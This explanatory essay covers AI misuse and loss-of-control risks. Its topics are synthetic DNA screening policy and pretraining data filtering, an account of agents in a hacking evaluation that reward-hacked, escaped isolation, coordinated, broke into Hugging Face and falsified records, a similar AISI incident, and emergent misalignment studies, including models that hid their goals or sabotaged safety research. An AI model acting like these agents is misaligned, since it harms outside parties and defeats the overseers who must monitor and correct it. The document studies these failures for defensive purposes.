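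In October 2023, researchers from Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well suppliers screen DNA orders by ordering genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with shared screening rules. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt concluded that such material was surprisingly easy to get, even from companies that check orders.

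That was a poor result for what many people regard as the strongest defence available. But it reflects practice in 2023, and the people placing the orders were trained biologists who knew what to ask for. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four tools that their developers had since updated to cope with AI-designed sequences. Two performed well immediately and the other two improved after upgrades, though Horvitz thinks new methods are urgently needed as AI advances.

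### From voluntary guidance to binding rules

Esvelt mainly blamed governments for leaving screening to suppliers' goodwill. A careful supplier pays for its checks and may lose customers to a careless one, so a rule that applies to every supplier can help those that are careful. This partly explains why the industry wants regulation. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer rules that fall on another industry, but the manufacturers were asking to be regulated themselves.

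On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, describes the rules. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

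The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it doesn't cover people who work without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that these people do a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the whole market, but Congress has passed neither. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

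Britain has had guidance since 2024 but no binding rule. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering legislation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium.

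These gaps matter because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. But American buyers account for roughly 30–40% of the market, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. A country can therefore improve safety well beyond its borders without a treaty. It would be much harder to do this by slowing down AI.

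Screening also seems to be good value. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how many attacks would happen without screening, but free software keeps the cost low enough that screening is worthwhile even if that number isn't very high.

Narayanan and Kapoor worried that calling bioterrorism an "AI risk" would lead governments to restrict models when they should restrict materials. But in 2026, fear of AI seems to have helped produce a restriction on materials. An American advisory board had recommended paying attention to DNA orders in 2006, and the government took 20 years to back screening with verification and serious penalties. If governments take this long to adopt one of the cheapest and least controversial targeted remedies, it's hard to be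 confident that they will adopt a dozen others in time. Slower AI development would help by giving the rules time to take effect before models improve much further.

### If screening becomes less reliable

Screening is a downstream defence, but AI can still weaken it, because software that looks for known threats may miss a dangerous sequence that AI has redesigned. AI developers can help make screening more effective. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins to help suppliers judge an order. The mark appears only in designs from tools whose makers add it, and an attacker would presumably choose another tool.

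Even supporters of screening don't want to depend on it. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). But it says screening may become less robust than it had hoped, in which case it would give screening lower priority. It is also starting a programme on other physical materials and laboratory services, and wants to develop ways to pass warnings to the police.

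Other defences work after an outbreak has begun. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many, as 王 reports. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. In October the British government announced a laboratory that will use frontier AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, with much of the companies' share provided as free use of their models. As in cybersecurity, some of the defences need the same capable AI that makes people worry about attacks.

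### How much AI helps beginners

The main fear about AI and biology is that AI could let untrained people do what only experts can do now. Researchers can test part of this safely by giving beginners harmless tasks and comparing those who have AI with those who don't.

The most realistic trial was fairly reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from AI.

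Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025, when it tested planning rather than laboratory work. People who used its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible if AI improves beginners' plans more than their laboratory work, which would be a good reason to concentrate on the physical steps.

But both trials used models from 2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical skill. The trials are therefore weak evidence about what a beginner could do now, and relaxing any safeguard because of them would be unwise.

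### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also target this risk by filtering dangerous documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns from them. Most safeguards instead teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and someone who gets around the refusal can use it.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They used a small AI model to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the same number of documents from the unfiltered data.

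Filtering the training data reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Its performance on ordinary science, general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

The filter's small side effects are more impressive than its benefit. The model kept two-thirds of its advantage after filtering, and the unfiltered model had so little knowledge to begin with that the experiment can't show what filtering would do to a frontier model. Deciding what to remove is also hard. The method that best recognised harmful documents in a preliminary test did not help when the researchers added it to the filter for real training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test's AI-written documents did not resemble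 real training data closely enough.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data for open-weight models, where it matters most because anyone who downloads such a model can train it further to remove its refusals. Earlier safeguards had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous biological text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. In a blog post on the project, the research group EleutherAI explains that a model with no dangerous knowledge is unlikely to help an attacker even if it never refuses.

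*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, a follow-up by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford University, suggests that filters can be more precise. The researchers removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the filter made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient in computing power, while the model kept its abilities in related fields. The effect was much stronger than the one Anthropic found earlier, but the model was tiny by the standards of 2026.

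### Models that can look things up

The main objection to filtering is that a model can still look up information that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool, and modern agents routinely search the internet. A company that runs its own model can restrict those searches, but nobody can restrict them for an open-weight model on a private computer.

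A sufficiently capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology that a filter leaves in. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, warns companies against treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects even aggressive filtering to work only for a time, and wants developers of open-weight models to invest in tamper resistance.

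This objection is convincing for the most capable agents. Filtering is still worthwhile for weaker models, since it costs little and an attacker who has to find the right documents may fail to recognise them. For stronger models, the physical defences matter more, because an agent that works out a dangerous design still needs someone to make it. A DNA supplier's check also works the same way whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI agent is behind the order.

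### Why the same filter would fail for cyberattacks

Filtering is practical in biology because dangerous biology is a small part of a model's training data, and a model can help a doctor, a lawyer or a programmer without it. By contrast, models learn to find software flaws from the same ordinary code that teaches them to program, so a filter strict enough to remove that skill would also ruin them for programming, which many customers buy them for.

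The main remedy for cyberattacks, permanently removing the flaw from the program, is just as hard to apply to biological weapons, because doctors can't remove people's vulnerability to every possible disease. Vetted access is easier to apply, since a company can check whether a user is a vaccine researcher much as it checks whether one is a security engineer.

If a government treated biological weapons and cyberattacks simply as "AI misuse" and required developers to filter out all dangerous knowledge, it would gain a safeguard in biology with little downside, but models would become much worse at programming. Relying instead on finding and repairing weaknesses would make software safer but leave people exposed to new pathogens. Separating the risks in this case changes which remedy looks right, even though both can begin with the same person misusing the same model.

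Filtering may still help with more than one hazard. Chen and colleagues suggest removing documents that describe how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work, which might make a model less able and less inclined to do either. Developers would need a different filter for this and have to test it separately, because they can't tell from a model's ignorance of pathogens whether it will follow their instructions.

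## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: one event, three diagnoses

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing some of its models, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without anyone telling them to. A typical cyberattack, and any plausible biological attack, involves someone who means to do harm, but this break-in did not.

Some people soon blamed the break-in on the way OpenAI had trained its models, others on poor computer security, and others on a company that hadn't organised itself to control its own agents. Each explanation comes with its own remedies, and we can ask whether each remedy would have prevented this break-in and whether it would still work on a more capable system.

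### An exam with impossible questions

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

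Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs could not be hacked through the specified flaw, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what happened next. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release,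 and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked, not to steal answers. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected an automated marker to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted the flags they already had.

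Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Some declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and left. Another paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO" on the board.

### What the agents reached, and who noticed

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent can try again after a failure far faster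 than a person can.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own research computers, and on 20 July they connected the two attacks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the delay at about a week and points out that the next target could be a bank or a hospital.

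OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using a shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded that service, responders found that it had been under an intruder's control, took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits in its technical report that the leaders in charge of the response hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

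The outside investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the research model. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact what they wrote, although they state that they disclosed any important redactions. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, to read most of it. Readers commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms, and one called for the kind of access and independence that American air-crash investigators have.

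The evidence about what the agents did is still fairly good, because the investigators had records of slightly over 90% of the activity on the main message board. The evidence about why they did it is weaker, because the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of that.

### Diagnosis one: the models were misaligned

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that stronger containment will eventually fail if models keep improving. He wants developers to fix the training that produces such behaviour, but concedes that nobody knows how. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise treats the break-in as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. Amodei also concluded that the whole industry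 should slow down while researchers work on the problem.

OpenAI's review of its own training supports this diagnosis. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent is reward hacking when it finds an unintended way to earn the reward. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents searched more and more for hidden files and marking code, and tested the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI also found that agents shared information without permission more often as the run went on.

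Better training could well have prevented the break-in. An agent that reports an impossible task and stops has no reason to attack anyone. However, training can't be the whole explanation, because the same models behaved very differently in another setting. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

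Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start an attack may not be enough when a company runs thousands of them. Suppose OpenAI launches 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of starting an attack. At least one almost certainly will. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the probability that at least one does is still 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. These figures are invented, and they overstate the danger in one respect, because a lone agent among 9,999 well-behaved ones would struggle to recruit helpers. But training has to be extremely reliable before a company can do without other safeguards.

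For a system much more capable than its overseers, alignment offers more than any other remedy, because people don't have to outwit a system that isn't working against them. But it is hard to tell whether alignment training has succeeded. The agents in the July incident wrote openly about what they were doing, but a more capable system might behave well only when it expects people to be watching.

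Slower development would have prevented the July break-in only if OpenAI had used the time to follow up on its warnings. It paused the tests briefly in early July and fixed the flaws it had found, but it missed the larger problem. The better case for a slowdown concerns later models, because researchers could use the time to learn from agents that are still clumsy.

### Diagnosis two: OpenAI neglected basic security

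According to Kapoor and Narayanan, cybersecurity practitioners have mostly seen the incident as a failure to take basic precautions, not as a sign that AI hacking has reached a new level. Their remedies are to isolate risky tests properly, monitor them while they run, and hold the company accountable when it does neither.

OpenAI already had software that read its models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) and flagged dangerous behaviour, but it didn't run that software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its late-August version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because by then OpenAI had studied the incident and made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff on call on 27 June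 did not act on one.

Proper isolation might have prevented the incident without any monitoring. Mowshowitz objects to the idea that OpenAI merely set up its servers badly, because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. But he accepts that cutting the test off from every network would have made the break-in much harder, and thinks OpenAI didn't do this because it would have been remarkably expensive. If so, OpenAI could probably have prevented the incident but chose not to bear the expense.

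Security measures are less dependable against a more capable system. A company can completely isolate an agent for a test, but customers want agents that can use the internet and other software. Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the records they examined, agents had inserted false entries while testing ways to fool the automated marker. The entries they found were small and obvious, and the agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning. The reasoning of later models may be harder to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

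### Diagnosis three: OpenAI wasn't organised to control its agents

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they expect those methods to fail against more capable agents unless people keep improving them. They want research on control, governance standards for AI companies, and clear liability for what agents do.

The missed warnings are good evidence that the failure was partly organisational. OpenAI had monitors that it didn't switch on, and some of its staff had seen the message board weeks before the leaders who handled the July outage understood it. A rule about who must be told of such behaviour and who can stop a test might have fixed these problems, but more research would not have fixed either.

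OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. Responders to its most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to stop the test if someone had classed the alert as severe. The rule should remain useful as models improve, but only while the monitors can still detect the behaviour that sets off an alert.

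Liability works less directly, by giving a company that must pay for the harm its agents do a reason to take precautions. The precautions OpenAI neglected were ordinary ones. But the harm in this case was small, and no company could pay for a catastrophe, so liability gives companies too little reason to prepare for the worst cases.

FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) puts less blame on the company. The title refers to Charles Perrow's 1984 argument, made after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that complex technological systems will have accidents however well people manage them. FAI compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and infected some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, and specialists then spent more than 15 years building a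 network of such teams that trusted one another enough to share information. FAI wants similar bodies for incidents involving AI agents, and warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

Such a body could have helped Hugging Face find out who was attacking it and might have spread news of the earlier warnings, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents from getting out. Perrow went further than FAI and suggested that society might redesign or abandon technologies whose accidents it can't prevent. FAI answers that an accident can cost less than rebuilding a technology, and that people learn from failures. That answer is reasonable for a break-in that did little lasting damage, but it doesn't apply to the kind of accident that people who want to halt AI development have in mind, which would leave nobody in a position to learn.

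### Was it only OpenAI?

OpenAI's carelessness is probably not the whole explanation, because a more careful organisation had the same trouble in the same month: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

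| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | An unreleased OpenAI research model | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 10 of 122 test runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Allowed |
| Tasks | Many were impossible | Some wrongly appeared impossible |
| Live monitoring built for the test | Not in use | None |
| Discovery | The victim's announcement, then an internal alert | An internal alert |
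| Outcome | A successful break-in | No real-world harm found |

AISI has no product to sell and exists to find dangerous behaviour, so commercial pressure can't explain its incident. It also responded much faster than OpenAI, ending every run within an hour of the alert. But like OpenAI, it had left a gap in its monitoring. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

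The AISI test also allows a rough comparison between models under the same security. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 43 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 35 runs; and the other five models took none. This uneven spread suggests that poor security wasn't the only cause and that differences between the models mattered, but the evidence is weak because most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. Impossible tasks aren't a full explanation either, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

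The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports other cases. According to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped isolation to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan mention further cases at OpenAI, including an attempt to upload malicious software to a public code repository. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, suspects that a serious incident made public by one company usually means there are many undisclosed ones at all the companies.

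So negligence at one company is not enough to explain the pattern. The common cause may be how developers train agents, but it may also be how they test them, since OpenAI and AISI both gave very capable agents hard hacking tasks with safeguards off and nobody watching closely. Either way, a remedy applied only to OpenAI would miss much of the problem.

### How much control did OpenAI lose?

Loss of control comes in degrees. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The July incident was milder than either. OpenAI's staff began shutting the agents down within hours of understanding what was happening, but they did not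 stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has its own scale for loss of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents together at Level 2. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 2 as isolated incidents or several research findings that point the same way, and Level 5 as a fundamental breakdown of control in which corrective measures no longer work. But Level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, and the agents that falsified records and broke into another company came closer to that than the Level 2 rating suggests.

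On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found access credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back into OpenAI's systems. In a worse incident, agents could do this deliberately to keep access to a company's systems from one model to the next, and could tamper with the systems meant to find them. The July agents were trying to pass an exam, and nothing suggests that they had such a plan.

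### One event under two headings

The incident was both a loss of control and a cyberattack, and each made the other worse. If the agents had been poor hackers, they would have stayed inside the test. Because they had escaped OpenAI's control, they attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and nobody could call off the attack. Each system they broke into gave them more resources, which by 19 July included administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers.

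A safeguard against misuse also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' filters against hacking requests blocked it, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the US government had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Mowshowitz doubts that better access would have kept the agents out, since GLM-5.2 was useful mainly for working out afterwards what they had done. Better access would at least have saved time. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users, but most potential victims have no such arrangement.

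Separate agencies for misuse and loss of control could easily overlook this conflict, since the filters stopped strangers from getting help with hacking, which is what a misuse agency would want.

On the other hand, Hugging Face is safer from both hazards if it repairs the flaws the agents used and its users stop leaving passwords exposed online. Gruetzemacher likewise recommends investing immediately in measures that leave a runaway AI less to attack, for cases where people could never regain control of it.

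Some people fear deliberate copies of the attack more than another accident. FAI reports that Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by August, worries more about criminals or hostile states launching swarms of agents on purpose. OpenAI expects such attacks in the near term and thinks they will be more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also worries more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI wiping out humanity. Better training or tighter control at OpenAI would not stop an attacker who has a similar model, so defences at the target matter most against deliberate attacks.

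### What OpenAI and the authorities did next

OpenAI acted on all three diagnoses. It paused some of its training and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run, a limited slowdown. It also began rewarding models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, and began teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents. Mowshowitz quotes a new requirement for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". For security, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that it trains or tests with tools.

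These measures cover each other's weaknesses. Monitoring can catch an agent whose training has failed, and isolation limits the damage if nobody reads the alert in time. But OpenAI designed the measures and decides when they are good enough.

State governments have started to challenge that arrangement. *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that fifteen attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the break-in. California sued the company on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which is close to the security practitioners' diagnosis. The missed warnings of May and June are likely to help its case. If California wins, AI companies will have a stronger reason to take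 known precautions, but a court can't order them to use an alignment method that nobody has found yet.

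## Emergent misalignment: experiments on whether risks share a cause inside the model

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents cheated on a test, planted false entries in records and broke into another company. These three faults may have had a single source inside the model. If so, instead of correcting each one separately, a developer could remove that source and reduce all three, along with faults that nobody had noticed yet.

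Researchers have looked for a shared cause mainly by fine-tuning models, or training finished models further on a narrow set of examples. They then check whether the model's behaviour has changed on subjects the examples didn't cover.

### A model trained to write insecure code

The best-known experiment is by Betley and colleagues, who released it in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 coding examples. In each, someone who seems to be a beginner asks for a simple program, and the assistant supplies one with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

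The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes said that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. In other answers, it praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice without any warning. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

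Owain Evans, one of the researchers and director of the non-profit TruthfulAI, describes the control conditions in his 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*. When the team kept the same requests but replaced the flawed code with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. It also almost disappeared when they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. So writing flawed code was not enough to cause the effect, and it mattered that the assistant was misleading someone.

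The effect is also inconsistent, and the same model can answer a question normally and then maliciously when asked again. On eight main test questions, GPT-4o gave malicious answers only some of the time, while the stronger GPT-4.1 did so substantially more often. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why it is bad to give a beginner code with the hidden flaw. But later researchers used other narrow datasets and got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion parameters.

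Evans's team also ran a small survey that described the experiment and asked people to predict the result. The respondents did not expect it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to list AI hazards in advance, because a careful list might have included writing insecure code but is unlikely to have named praising Nazis as a consequence.

### Why bad behaviour spreads

In Evans's explanation, a chatbot plays a character, the assistant, which is normally helpful and honest. Writing insecure code is out of character for it, so fine-tuning on that code could make the assistant malicious only about Python or malicious in general. On this account, the second is more likely because the text that models learn from contains many generally malicious characters and very few who are malicious only about Python.

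A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that before fine-tuning there is a 98.9% probability that the assistant is helpful, 1% that it is malicious in general and 0.1% that it is malicious only about code. A helpful assistant leaves a hidden flaw in one program out of 20, and either kind of malicious assistant always does. After three flawed programs, the probabilities are about 1% for helpful, 90% for generally malicious and 9% for malicious only about code. The examples make the helpful character much less likely, but both malicious characters would produce them equally often, so general malice stays ten times as likely as the narrow kind. If the user had asked for the flaw, a helpful assistant would also have supplied it, so the examples would be no evidence of malice. Fine-tuning doesn't literally work like this, and real models changed less completely, but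 the calculation reproduces the pattern in the controls.

Some direct evidence supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow bad behaviour alone if researchers add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. Without that penalty, the model learns the general version, which fits the training examples better and is harder to disturb.

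In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked inside the model for the malicious character. They first showed that insecure code is not the only training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of several other subjects had the same effect, while fine-tuning it on correct advice about those subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

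They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate "features", each of which tends to correspond to some recognisable idea. The search had three steps:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the bad fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 that had become more active.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the ordinary GPT-4o, to see whether it would start to misbehave.
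3. They took the ten with the strongest effect and weakened them in the misaligned models, to see whether the misbehaviour would stop.

The most influential feature is active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and weakening it largely suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

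Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web pages that models learn from and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This is the strongest evidence that different kinds of misbehaviour can have a common cause inside a model. However, strengthening the toxic persona led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, which came from a feature for sarcasm. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also mentioned wanting control more often, while those fine-tuned on bad advice gave harmful advice more often. The ten features are related but not identical, so they are better described as a small group of related causes than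 as a single cause.

A small family of features is still much easier to monitor than a long list of behaviours. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, though the model still passed every behavioural test. Misalignment appeared in those tests only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. A developer who monitored the feature would therefore have had an early warning of several problems at once.

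Developers could also try to keep bad examples out of the training data, but that is less dependable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned and still get past a monitor like those the company uses. Claude eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The team deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor. Still, the result suggests that a dataset can teach bad character without containing anything that looks dangerous. That would make such data harder to filter out than dangerous biology, where a filter has a definite subject to look for.

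### Cheating that leads to worse

These experiments may have little practical relevance, since few developers would deliberately train a model to deceive beginners. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is more worrying because its training was close to what developers actually use. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the researchers put a Claude model through the company's usual coding training, where it earned a score for completing tasks. On some tasks it could get the score without doing the work, and it learned to cheat on them.

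As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When someone asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned in private that it really wanted as much reward as possible, that people wouldn't like this, and that it should say something else. It then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers let it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research.

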